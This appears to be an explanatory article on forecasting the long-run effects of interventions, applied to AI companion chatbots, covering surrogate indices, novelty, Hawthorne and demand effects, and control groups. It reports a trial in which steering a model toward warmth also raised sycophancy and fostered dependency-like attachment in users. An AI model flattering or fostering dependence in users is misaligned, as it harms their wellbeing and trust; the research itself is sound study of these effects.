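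The results for behaviour and special education are weaker than those for test scores. Preschool gave schools an extra year to identify children for special education, and children tend to keep that status once they have it, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the programme caused more difficulties. When Durkin and colleagues filled in missing data with estimates, the differences in special education and serious offences were no longer statistically significant, while the test-score differences barely changed.

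No one knows why the scores reversed. The children offered a place did not go on to worse schools or teachers. Durkin and colleagues suggest that preschools spent too much time on skills that other children soon pick up, such as naming letters, and that adults managing a class of 20 four-year-olds gave them little chance to practise self-control. They offer these explanations as speculation and had not registered their hypotheses in advance. The programme has also changed. According to Chalkbeat's *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, the early findings contributed to a 2016 state law intended to raise its quality.

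Sixth-grade results may not predict later outcomes either. At that age, the Boston children seemed to have gained nothing from preschool. The Tennessee children's lower scores are a poor result in themselves, but we can't tell from them how many will go to college or find work.

### Adult results of 29 programmes

Two studies can show that a later effect may go in the opposite direction from an early score, but not how often this happens. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, searched for every American randomised trial of an educational programme that measured effects at the end of the programme and in adulthood. They found 29 programmes, including preschools, home visits by nurses, reading tuition and drug-prevention courses. The adult measurements came an average of 14 years after the programme ended and covered outcomes such as education,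 employment, crime and substance use.

When the researchers averaged all the outcomes within each programme, the typical effect was 0.14 SD at the end of the programme, 0.07 after six to twelve months, 0.06 after one to two years and 0.04 in adulthood. Counting each outcome separately gave a larger adult effect of 0.11 SD. An effect of 0.05 SD corresponds to about three extra people in every hundred going to college. Effects usually faded at first, then stayed at about the same small size into adulthood. Boston's pattern, in which the effect disappeared and then recovered strongly, was not typical.

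Hart and colleagues then tested whether programmes with larger early effects had larger adult effects. The best-fitting line was:

adult effect = 0.03 + 0.13 × effect at programme end

The model forecasts an adult effect of 0.07 SD for a programme with an early effect of 0.30 SD, and 0.03 SD for a programme with no early effect. Most of the average adult effect was therefore unrelated to the early scores. The estimated slope, 0.13 SD of adult effect per SD of early effect, was not statistically distinguishable from zero and depended heavily on single studies. It fell to 0.04 without the Perry Preschool, an intensive programme from the 1960s, and rose to 0.21 without Higher Achievement, an after-school programme for able pupils.

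Early gains in social and emotional skills did not predict adult effects any better. Programmes with larger early gains had slightly smaller adult effects, but the estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Waiting a year or two after a programme ended seemed to make adult effects easier to predict. Effects measured then corresponded almost one to one with adult effects (a slope of 0.94). This is the most encouraging result for avoiding twenty-year studies, but it comes from only 13 programmes. Among the eight that used the same measures at both earlier points, the slope was 0.71 and no longer significant.

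### Chance findings and missing measurements

Many psychologists doubt that sleeper effects, which seem to appear late, are real, partly because chance can produce them. A study that follows people for decades may measure dozens of outcomes, and its researchers will naturally highlight the striking ones. Hart and colleagues calculate that a trial of average size in their collection, after losing a fifth of its participants, could detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or more. If the true effect were 0.04 SD, any significant positive result from such a trial would be at least five times the true effect.

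The Perry Preschool's reputation rests partly on a reduction in crime among the boys who attended, but Michael Anderson's 2008 re-analysis found only weak support for that reduction and little sign of it in similar programmes. This criticism applies less to the Boston study, because it is much larger and its results for graduation, admissions tests and college all agree. Its finding that boys benefited more than girls deserves more caution, since splitting a sample into groups makes chance findings more likely. Chance is unlikely to explain the Tennessee results, because the sixth-grade deficits appeared in all three subjects and were highly significant.

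Other sceptics accept the late effect but suspect that the programme had a lasting effect from the start that the researchers failed to measure. The disciplinary results in Boston fit this explanation. Hart and colleagues favour a version in which a programme has many small effects on a child's skills, relationships and surroundings, and these keep reinforcing one another after the original gain fades. Their data are consistent with this process, but the study was not designed to test it, and a theory with so many small causes is hard to disprove.

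If a late effect is a chance finding, there was no real effect to predict, but if it came from a lasting change that researchers overlooked, better early measurements might have predicted it.

### When an early measure can replace a late one

Medical researchers face the same problem when they test cancer drugs. Patients may live for years, so a trial often measures whether tumours shrink and uses that as a surrogate outcome for survival. It isn't enough that patients with smaller tumours usually live longer. The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition in 1989. Among people with the same early measurement and the same background, those who had the treatment must do as well later, on average, as those who did not:

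average Y given S, X and treatment = average Y given S, X and no treatment

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the early measurement and X is the person's background before the trial. If the condition holds, then once we know S and X, knowing who was treated tells us nothing more about Y. This requires that the treatment affect the late outcome only through the early measure, and that no hidden cause influence both the early measure and the late outcome. Cheerful people, for example, may report less loneliness and also keep their jobs longer. An app that reduced loneliness without making anyone more cheerful might then do nothing for employment.

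The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, shows how a plausible surrogate, in this case fewer extra heartbeats, can fail to predict survival. Heart-attack survivors with frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats. The trial admitted only patients in whom a drug had already done this, then randomly gave them the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on matching placebos. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but they could also cause fatal heart rhythms.

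### How a surrogate index works

One early measure will rarely capture everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several. Their method needs two sets of data. One is a trial that recorded early outcomes but ended too soon to record the late one. The other follows different people for long enough to record both, and need not include anyone who had the treatment. The calculation has three steps:

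1. In the long-running data, estimate how the late outcome depends on the early measures and on people's backgrounds.
2. Use that relationship to predict the late outcome of each person in the trial. This prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's. The difference is the forecast long-run effect.

The forecast is correct under three assumptions. Assignment in the trial must be random, or as good as random once the analysts allow for people's backgrounds. The early measures must together meet Prentice's condition. The third assumption, which Athey and colleagues call comparability, is that people with the same early measures and background have the same late outcomes, on average, in both datasets. Randomisation satisfies the first assumption, but analysts can't test the other two with these datasets, because neither contains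 both the treatment and the late outcome.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training scheme for people on welfare, for which they had nine years of records. They set aside the later results from Riverside County and forecast them using data from three other places. Training had raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. Using the first 18 months of data on jobs, earnings and welfare receipt, the method forecast 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would continue gave 11.7 points, nearly twice the true figure. The method was much less accurate with only the first three months of data, when it forecast 1.1 points.

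This was a favourable test, because the early and late outcomes were much the same and the nine-year average included the first 18 months. The result also depended heavily on Prentice's condition. When the researchers dropped that condition and kept their other assumptions, the same 18 months of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise, so it was unclear from the data whether the training had helped at all.

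Adding measures helps most when a treatment can improve one of them without bringing the benefits that usually accompany that improvement. Athey and colleagues give the example of clicks on advertisements. When advertisements are informative, people who click often buy the product, so clicks predict sales. A clickbait advertisement attracts clicks from people who have no interest in the product, so a sales forecast based on clicks alone would be too high. Recording how long people stay on the website would reveal some of the error.

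### An invented companion trial

Suppose a four-week trial finds that a companion lowers loneliness by 0.20 SD. The researchers want to forecast its effect ten years later on a combined score for health, work and relationships. In a long-running survey, people who are 1 SD less lonely do 0.30 SD better on this score. The researchers therefore forecast a gain of 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06 SD.

But suppose the companion also reduces time with friends by 0.30 SD, which the trial did not measure, and each additional 1 SD of time with friends raises the life outcome by 0.40 SD. All the numbers in this example are invented, including the reduction in time with friends.

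| Route to the life outcome | Effect of the companion (SD) | Change in life outcome per 1 SD | Contribution (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less loneliness | 0.20 | +0.30 | +0.06 |
| Less time with friends | 0.30 | −0.40 | −0.12 |
| Total | | | −0.06 |

The forecast is +0.06, but the true effect is −0.06. The trial measured loneliness correctly, and a larger trial would only have made the researchers more confident in the wrong answer. If they had also measured time with friends, the index would have given −0.06, provided that the companion affected the life outcome only through loneliness and time with friends.

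The example assumes that loneliness and time with friends are unrelated in the survey, but people who see more of their friends are probably less lonely. A forecast based on loneliness alone would then count some of the benefit of seeing friends as a benefit of being less lonely, which would make the forecast even more favourable.

The same mistake can hide a benefit. Suppose another companion has no effect on loneliness over four weeks but gives shy users enough confidence to spend 0.15 SD more time with friends. With the same invented numbers, they would be 0.06 SD better off in the long run, but a forecast based on loneliness would be zero. A null result like Guingrich and Graziano's therefore can't rule out a later benefit or a later harm.

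Social AI is too new for anyone to have followed its users for decades, so even a study that measured more outcomes would have to base its long-term forecasts on surveys of people who lived most of their lives without social AI. When those people became less lonely, it was often because they had made friends, found a partner or moved closer to family. Their later lives may be a poor guide to those of people who became less lonely by talking to Replika.

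## How novelty distorts the first weeks of use

Forecasts from early measurements can also go wrong because the product was still new to its users. A novelty effect is a change in how people respond to something because it is new, and it weakens with repeated exposure. Someone who downloads a companion app may spend the first week finding out what it can do, but by the sixth week its replies may have become predictable. The opposite process is familiarisation, in which people get more from a tool as they learn to use it. The same user might get bland replies at first and better ones after learning how much to tell the app.

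Novelty wears off while people are still using the product, whereas fadeout happens after a programme ends. Novelty also differs from the Hawthorne effect, a change in behaviour caused by being studied, which could last as long as the researchers keep watching.

### How the length of a trial changes its result

Suppose a companion has a lasting benefit of 0.10 SD. Its newness adds another 0.30 SD on the first day, and this extra benefit halves every two weeks. Then:

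benefit at week t = 0.10 + 0.30 × ½^(t ÷ 2)

If researchers measure the benefit throughout a trial and average the results, the answer depends on when they stop. For a trial of T weeks, the average is:

average benefit = 0.10 + 0.30 × (1 − ½^(T ÷ 2)) ÷ (0.693 × T ÷ 2)

In a four-week trial, the average benefit is 0.10 + 0.30 × (0.75 ÷ 1.386), or 0.26 SD. A second invented product also has a lasting benefit of 0.10 SD, but it frustrates beginners, so it starts with a harm of 0.10 SD. The gap between its current effect and its lasting benefit halves every two weeks.

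| Length of trial | Average benefit if novelty fades (SD) | Average benefit if users must learn (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.35 | −0.07 |
| 4 weeks | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| 12 weeks | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 52 weeks | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The products are equally good in the long run, but a four-week trial would make the first look excellent and the second useless. Using only the final measurement helps, but the benefits at the end of week 4 are 0.175 and 0.05 SD, so the first product still looks more than three times as good as the second.

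A single product can have both problems. If its novelty fades faster than its users learn, the benefit will fall and then partly recover.

### Earlier evidence from classrooms and chatbots

Educational researchers were arguing about novelty by the early 1980s. James Kulik and his colleagues pooled studies that compared computer-based teaching with ordinary lessons in secondary schools. The computer's advantage was about 0.56 standard deviations in studies of up to four weeks, but about 0.20 in studies of more than eight. The educational psychologist Richard Clark argued in 1983 that pupils had tried harder because the machines were new. He also thought that much of the advantage came from better-designed lessons rather than the computers. The smaller advantage in longer studies fits a novelty effect, but short and long studies may differ in other ways, such as how closely their tests match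 the lessons.

Later research on gamification (the use of points, badges, stories and other game elements outside games) could follow the same students over time. *Overcoming the novelty effect in online gamified learning systems* describes a common pattern in which activity starts high and drops a few weeks later. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) reports a more complicated pattern among 756 Brazilian students in introductory programming courses. Students in 2016 used ordinary practice software, while those in 2017 and 2018 used a version in which correct answers earned strength and weapons to fight a monster together.

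The game's effect on how much students practised began to shrink after four weeks and kept shrinking until some point between weeks 6 and 10. It then partly recovered, which the researchers attribute to students getting used to the game. A four-week trial would have missed the decline, and an eight-week one might have ended near the lowest point. The researchers compared students from different years instead of assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. They measured submissions, coding time and logins, which don't show whether anyone became a better programmer.

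The same paper reviews earlier comparisons with varying results. In one, game elements improved psychology students' results on the first of three tests but not on the other two. In another, the effect of gamification declined during the first term but not during the second, after the teachers had changed the game. A 2019 meta-analysis found no significant relationship between the length of a programme and its effect on behaviour. Evaluators therefore have no standard correction for novelty to apply to a short trial.

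Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis (2021) studied whether people would grow friendlier with Mitsuku, a chatbot that relied largely on hand-written rules. They asked 118 people to chat with it seven times over three weeks, and their ratings of the relationship fell. Today's language models converse much better than Mitsuku did, so people's interest in them might last longer.

### A month with a steered chatbot

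In the spring of 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this with a modern language model. They paid 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

To vary how strongly the chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship, the researchers changed the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers it computes from a conversation before producing its next word. The usual method is to write instructions such as "be warm and friendly", but these give only rough control, and users can talk a chatbot out of them.

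They started with pairs of opposite replies to the same questions, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding it. From these they trained another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding the vector to the activations made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made them less likely:

new activations = original activations + strength × steering vector

The trial applied strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Zero left the model unchanged, the two positive strengths produced warm versions of the chatbot, and the two negative strengths produced detached ones.

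This control was hard for users to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its style halfway through a conversation, the steered model's style moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that relied on written instructions.

The vector changed sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as well as warmth. In separate tests across a slightly wider range of strengths, a measure of sycophancy rose from 37% at the most detached setting to 89% at the warmest. Some effects of the warm versions may therefore come from flattery.

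The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the five strengths. They also randomised whether people discussed their emotional lives or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. Of those who started the month-long study, 91% reached the final session, and attrition did not differ between the groups. As in the trial by Fang and colleagues, however, everyone used a chatbot, so the main results compare warm versions with detached ones.

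### How the appeal of warmth faded

In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the detached ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference had fallen to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and people had grown to like the detached ones more. A one-conversation trial would have overrated the warm versions and underrated the detached ones.

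The trial ended too soon to show whether the warm versions would have kept any advantage. If the gap had continued to close at the same average rate, it would have disappeared at about the thirty-first session. But the same two figures also fit a gap that levels off at 3 points and stays there for years.

Averaged over the month, participants felt 2.5 points more positive after talking to a warm version than after talking to a detached one, but this benefit also shrank as the sessions went on.

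Other responses followed a different pattern over time. Participants with a warm version of the AI saw it as more of a friend and less of a tool, by 14 points on a 100-point scale. This difference was present in the first weekly survey and did not change detectably afterwards, so a one-week trial would have measured it about as well as a four-week one.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling drawn to have it again). The two usually rise and fall together, but in drug addiction people can come to want a drug more while liking it less.

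The researchers measured liking by asking participants after each conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. They measured wanting through separation distress, asking participants each week to rate their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

According to a Harvard article on De Freitas's research, psychologists count separation distress as one of four signs of attachment. The others are staying close to someone, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. People show all four in healthy relationships, so separation distress alone does not show that someone is addicted.

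Separation distress rose over the month, especially with the warm versions, even as their advantage in appeal shrank. People who had talked to a warm version rated themselves 5.8 points more likely, out of 100, to seek AI companionship in future. Those who had discussed their emotional lives rated themselves 7.5 points more likely than those who had discussed politics. A single session had no detectable effect on these intentions a month later, so an experiment with one conversation would have missed the change.

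Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the researchers also recorded whether participants left at once at the end of the study or spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. In the month-long study, 44% said goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 points versus 36). The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after one session. But people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the warm versions than to the detached ones, partly because the most detached version also received many goodbyes. Some participants may have said goodbye only to be polite.

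The researchers then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen during the month.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23.0% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less had a profile that resembles dependency, but they may not have been becoming dependent. The classification counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in wanting would be enough. Wanting rose in 68% of participants and liking fell in 41%. If the two changes had been unrelated, about 28% of people (0.68 × 0.41) would have had this profile. The actual share was lower, so liking and wanting still tended to move together.

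The comparison between randomised groups is better evidence that the chatbot's behaviour mattered. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a detached one, one additional person showed the dependency-like profile, or about four in every hundred. When the researchers compared emotional conversations with a warm version to political conversations with a detached one, there was one additional person for every 11, or about nine in every hundred. This second comparison is closer to real companion use. The researchers call these figures the "number needed to harm", a term from epidemiology, but "harm" is a strong word because no one has yet linked the profile to later problems.

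### No gain in emotional or social health

Participants also completed questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social connections before and after the month. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and another for social health. The warm and detached versions had the same effect on emotional health (a difference of 0.00 SD, interval −0.05 to 0.05), and their effects on social health differed by 0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

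These intervals are much narrower than those in Guingrich and Graziano's trial of Replika. They make it unlikely that warmth itself brings more than a very small benefit or harm within a month of short daily conversations. They don't show whether either version was better than having no chatbot.

People who discussed their emotional lives finished the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD (interval 0.01 to 0.11). This could mean that emotional conversations did some harm or that political ones did some good. People who had only one session had about the same emotional health at follow-up as the emotional group, and worse than the political group. The researchers suggest that the emotional conversations were a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. But they did not randomly assign people to the one-session or month-long study, so the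 two sets of participants may have differed from the start. The comparison of goodbyes has the same weakness.

### What paid daily sessions leave out

The participants came from the general population, and the researchers paid them £12 an hour, with bonuses for completing each week. In ordinary life, people who get bored with a companion delete it. The payments gave bored participants a reason to stay, so liking may have fallen further in the trial than it would among people who choose to keep using an app.

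The study may also have missed some dependence because the researchers set the length and frequency of conversations, so no one could gradually move from ten minutes a day to three hours. Results from the general population may also not apply to the small number of people who are most vulnerable. The researchers looked for such groups and found that some were more susceptible overall, but did not find that a warm chatbot affected them differently from everyone else.

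Separation distress may have risen partly because the conversations were ending for good in the fourth week, along with the payments, which could have made people sadder whichever chatbot they had. That would not explain why the warm versions had a larger effect than the detached ones.

### Five days of personal advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, found no sign of novelty wearing off in a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. They asked people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days, and analysed data from the 992 who finished. The chatbot had no personal information about one group, had access to earlier conversations with another, and had the third group's answers to a long questionnaire.

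In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and more useful. Closeness rose by about 0.15 points a day, and the average rating was about 4.2. Neither form of personalisation made closeness rise faster. This agrees with the British trial, in which giving the chatbot a memory had few effects.

The rising ratings are consistent with familiarisation, but five days is too short to rule out a later fall. The Brazilian students' response to the game began to weaken only after four weeks. Akbulut and colleagues also gave participants a different topic each day and had no group without a chatbot, so the topics or the routine of the study might explain some of the increase.

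Akbulut and colleagues' evidence about willingness to take advice is stronger, because they randomly assigned people to the groups they compared. After the first session, people whose chatbot knew their questionnaire answers were 0.39 points less willing to follow its advice than people whose chatbot knew nothing about them. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's knowledge seemed intrusive before people got used to it. The gap then narrowed by about 0.05 points per session, so roughly half of it would remain by the fifth. An evaluator who stopped after one conversation would have overestimated how much this kind of personalisation reduced people's willingness to follow advice.

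The trial also found that after five days, people in the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot had a memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before. The questionnaire group did not show this decline. This is a concern that ratings of the chatbot would not reveal. Five days of self-reports can't establish that anyone will consult their friends less often, but if people did so for several years, that could matter more than the chatbot's popularity.

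### Models trained on first impressions

Novelty can affect a chatbot's design as well as its evaluation. AI companies commonly show people alternative replies, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more replies like the ones they chose. Most of these judgments concern a single conversation, and in the British trial the warm versions had their largest advantage over a single conversation.

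The researchers suggest that preference training may help explain why chatbots have become more sociable. They scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Recent models behaved roughly like the steered model at a strength of 0.3, close to the moderate setting of 0.5 that produced the most attachment and the greatest demand for future companionship. Participants liked the warmest setting less and became less attached to it. The trend doesn't prove that preference training caused the change, because companies may also have made their products friendlier on purpose.

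Collecting the ratings later would reduce the bias towards warmth but would not necessarily remove it. In the twentieth session, participants still rated the warm versions 4 points more engaging. A company that trained its model on those ratings would still favour warmth, even though the warm versions had brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health.

Counting how often people return would not be enough to establish lasting value, because return visits could reflect a growing desire to use a companion as well as continued enjoyment of it. The count would also miss people who stopped using a companion because it had helped them make friends.

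## Being studied, expecting to improve, and the choice of control group

Participants in a trial experience more than the chatbot itself. Guingrich and Graziano paid people $110 for three weeks, plus a bonus of up to $10 for each week of regular use. They sent reminders, checked screenshots, and asked the same 20 loneliness questions four times. On the first and last days, they also interviewed everyone about their friendships. Any of this could change how lonely people feel or say they are, and ordinary users of the app experience none of it.

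Researchers often call all the effects of being in a study the Hawthorne effect, but these effects work in different ways. Suppose a widower joins a trial of an AI companion. He may chat every evening because he knows someone will check (an effect of being observed). He may cheer up because a researcher took an interest in his life (an effect of attention). He may sleep better because he believes the app will help him (an effect of expectation, like the response to a placebo pill). Or he may feel no different but report less loneliness because he has guessed what the researchers hope to find (a demand effect).

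Observation, attention and expectation can change how participants feel, whereas a demand effect changes only their answers. Expectation probably exists outside the trial too, since people who download a companion usually hope it will help. An evaluator could reasonably count the effect of that hope as part of the product's benefit, although a diary might inspire the same hope.

Random assignment doesn't remove these influences, but it cancels out whatever affects both groups equally:

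measured benefit = chatbot's own benefit + study effects in the chatbot group − study effects in the control group

If the surveys reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD in both groups, they don't affect the result. But if expectation reduces it by 0.15 SD among chatbot users and 0.05 SD among controls, a useless chatbot will appear to reduce loneliness by 0.10 SD. The formula also assumes that the effects add together. If the surveys already gave people all the comfort a chatbot could, the trial would miss a benefit that ordinary users would get.

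*Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care* (Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination in doctors' waiting rooms. Vaccination rose in both trial groups, while public health data showed a fall. The researchers wondered whether the trial itself had caused the rise. If so, the comparison between the groups could still be fair, but neither group would resemble ordinary practice.

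### What happened at the Hawthorne plant

The Hawthorne effect is named after a telephone-equipment factory near Chicago. Between 1924 and 1927, engineers varied the lighting in rooms where women assembled relays and wound coils. According to the account that textbooks later repeated, output rose after every change, even when the engineers restored the original poor light. Many readers concluded that the workers were responding to attention.

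No one had formally analysed the figures from the Hawthorne lighting experiments, and experts believed they had been destroyed. Levitt and List (2009), in *Was There Really a Hawthorne Effect at the Hawthorne Plant?*, located them in archives in Milwaukee and Boston and found that the textbook pattern was "entirely fictional". The engineers changed the lighting on Sundays, when the factory was closed, so workers always first worked under the new lighting on a Monday. Output rose sharply on those Mondays, but it rose just as much on Mondays when the lighting stayed the same, because Saturday output was always very low.

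The longer trends were misleading too. In the first year, output rose to about 10% above its starting level during the experiments and fell back when they stopped for the summer. But when the engineers resumed the experiments in only one room, output also rose in the other two, and it fell in all three the following summer, so the summer declines were probably seasonal.

Levitt and List found some evidence of a subtler effect. Output was 3–4% higher during experiments, after they adjusted for weather, light levels and the general upward trend. This difference disappeared when they compared only days in the same room and month. Workers also seemed to respond more to artificial light, which the engineers controlled, than to daylight, but a typical change in artificial light changed output by less than 1%. The original experiments are therefore weak evidence that being studied changes people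 much.

### How large the effects are elsewhere

Better evidence comes from studies designed to measure the effect of being studied. *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect* (McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne, 2014) found 19 such studies, 12 of which reported at least one statistically significant effect. In the 14 studies with yes-or-no outcomes, being studied multiplied the odds of the behaviour by an average of 1.17 (confidence interval 1.06 to 1.30). If 50% of people would normally do something, this would raise the share to 54%. In the five of these studies that were randomised trials, the average was only 1.06 (confidence interval 0.98 to 1.14), which is compatible with no effect.

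These averages combine very different results. Intensive care staff used hand disinfectant on 29% of the occasions that called for it when a nurse watched them secretly, and on 45% when they knew they were being observed. Swedes interviewed before an election were only slightly more likely to vote than those interviewed afterwards (95% against 93%). Obstetricians estimated babies' weights no more accurately when they knew their accuracy was being studied. McCambridge and colleagues concluded that "there is no single Hawthorne effect", so evaluators have no standard figure to subtract from a trial's result.

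The effect can also fade quickly. In one of the studies, patients rated clinicians more highly when a researcher was sitting in, but the ratings returned to normal within 10 to 15 consultations. If participants in companion trials also get used to being studied, the effect would distort a longer trial less.

The review covered behaviour, and McCambridge and colleagues suggest that the effects on thoughts and emotions might be larger. The effects might therefore be larger in companion trials, whose main outcome is usually people's own account of their feelings.

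### Guessing what the researchers want

Participants in a companion trial know whether they have a chatbot, and a page of questions about loneliness makes the purpose fairly obvious. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, called such cues "demand characteristics". *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 52 studies in which researchers deliberately varied these cues. On average, the cues moved responses 0.21 SD towards the hypothesis, but the results varied so much that the effect in a new study could range from 0.89 SD towards the hypothesis to 0.46 SD away from it. A participant who dislikes the idea of a machine consoling her might under-report the comfort she gets, which would hide a real benefit.

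Most of those studies tested students in person. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,252 people on Prolific, the website from which Guingrich and Graziano also recruited. In one experiment, participants divided a dollar between themselves and a stranger. Some first read that the researchers expected them to give more than usual. Afterwards, 57% of this group thought the study was meant to show generosity, compared with 14% of the controls. But the group gave an average of 35 cents, not significantly more than the controls' 32. Revealing the hypothesis also had no detectable effect on people's moral judgments or on how much an exercise changed their attitudes to a group.

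Woodley and colleagues estimate that demand effects in such tasks are usually below 0.20 SD, which is fairly reassuring about the large effects in companion research. Demand effects of that size are too small to explain the whole 0.40 SD gap between De Freitas's caring chatbot and the one limited to grammar and sums. But several weeks of chatting may bring benefits no larger than 0.20 SD, and demand effects could account for much of them. The estimate also comes from experiments in which people did one task and left, unlike a study in which they spend three weeks answering to a researcher who has interviewed them about their friends.

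In Guingrich and Graziano's control group, players who attributed more of a mind to the word games also reported that the games had affected their relationships more. The correlation was 0.33, compared with 0.52 for Replika. Word games are unlikely to have changed many friendships, so part of the correlation among Replika users may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

### Recruiting people on a bad day

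Trials that recruit lonely people face a problem that would exist even if no one reacted to being studied. Loneliness varies from week to week, and people are more likely to qualify for such a trial in a bad week. When researchers measure them again, their scores will usually be closer to average, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In a simple case:

expected second score = average + r × (first score − average)

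Suppose the population averages 40 points on a loneliness scale, the correlation r between the first and second measurements is 0.7, and the trial recruits people who score 60. Their expected second score is 40 + 0.7 × 20 = 54, so they will seem to improve by six points without any help. If they used an app that made them four points lonelier, their scores would still fall by two points, and without a control group the harmful app would appear helpful. Equally lonely controls who didn't use the app would fall by six points, so comparing the two groups would reveal the harm.

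Natural recovery adds to the apparent improvement. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials that compared a treatment, a placebo and no treatment. In that analysis, spontaneous changes accounted for about 35% of the apparent effect of treatment in depression. The share could be quite different for loneliness, but the before-and-after improvement in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* may include both natural recovery and a placebo effect.

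### What each comparison group leaves in

Any randomly assigned control group accounts for regression to the mean, natural recovery and the time of year. The choice of control group determines which other explanations remain.

| Comparison group | What could still explain a difference | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| No contact between the first and last surveys | The chatbot, attention, extra surveys, expectation and demand | Is the whole package better than carrying on as usual? |
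| Waiting list | The chatbot, attention, expectation, demand and the effects of waiting | Is having the app now better than waiting for it? |
| Journaling | Conversation, and any difference in effort or expectation | Is chatting better than writing alone? |
| Word games | Conversation, talking about oneself, and expectation | Is chatting better than another daily pastime? |
| Non-social chatbot | The companion's warmth and interest, and expectation | Does the social behaviour help? |
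| Human partner | Everything that differs between a person and a chatbot, including the chance of friendship | Can a chatbot do as well as a person? |

Waiting lists are convenient and let everyone receive the product eventually, but they tend to make its effects look larger. *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression* (Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues, 2024) analysed 333 trials. Therapy's apparent effect was 0.95 SD against waiting lists and 0.63 SD against usual care. Patients in therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, but control groups improved by 0.37 SD on waiting lists and 0.64 SD with usual care. This may be partly because usual care can include real treatment, but people who expect help soon may also put off helping themselves.

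Cunningham, Kypri and McCambridge (2013), in *Exploratory randomized controlled trial evaluating the impact of a waiting list control*, tested this possibility with 185 problem drinkers. Everyone received the same personalised feedback about their drinking. The researchers told half that this was the treatment, and the other half that they were on a waiting list and would be treated in four weeks. Among people already trying to cut down, those who thought they were waiting drank 21 drinks a week at follow-up, compared with 14.5 for those who thought they had been treated. Among the rest, what they were told made little difference. The groups as a whole did not differ on any of the three planned outcomes, so this evidence is only suggestive.

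Missing out on a treatment can discourage people from changing or motivate them to change. *Research participation effects* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) mentions a weight-loss trial in which people who had hoped for the new programme were disappointed not to get it. Some then became less inclined to change their habits, and others more inclined. A lonely person on the waiting list for an AI companion might likewise give up on finding company for a month, or decide to ring an old friend.

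Evaluators can't just lower every waiting-list result by the same proportion, though. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* reports that therapy chatbots reduced depression by 0.53 SD compared with self-help books but only 0.19 SD compared with waiting lists. If the type of control group were all that mattered, we would expect the larger effect in the waiting-list studies. Only five studies used books and three used waiting lists, and they may have differed in many other ways.

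An active control is a stricter test if participants expect it to help as much as the treatment. Someone who signs up for help with loneliness and receives Wordle may expect little from it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, a study of a well-being app by its designers, gave the control group attention exercises and questionnaires meant to raise the same hopes of feeling better, and the same motivation to please the researchers, as the app.

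Active controls may also have effects of their own. If word games gave people something to talk about with their families, Replika could have helped just as much and the trial would still have found no difference. The problem is greater when the control is another chatbot, because both might have the same benefit or harm. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, compared a therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and addressed this problem by adding a third group that only answered the questionnaires.

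### A stranger, a chatbot or one sentence a day

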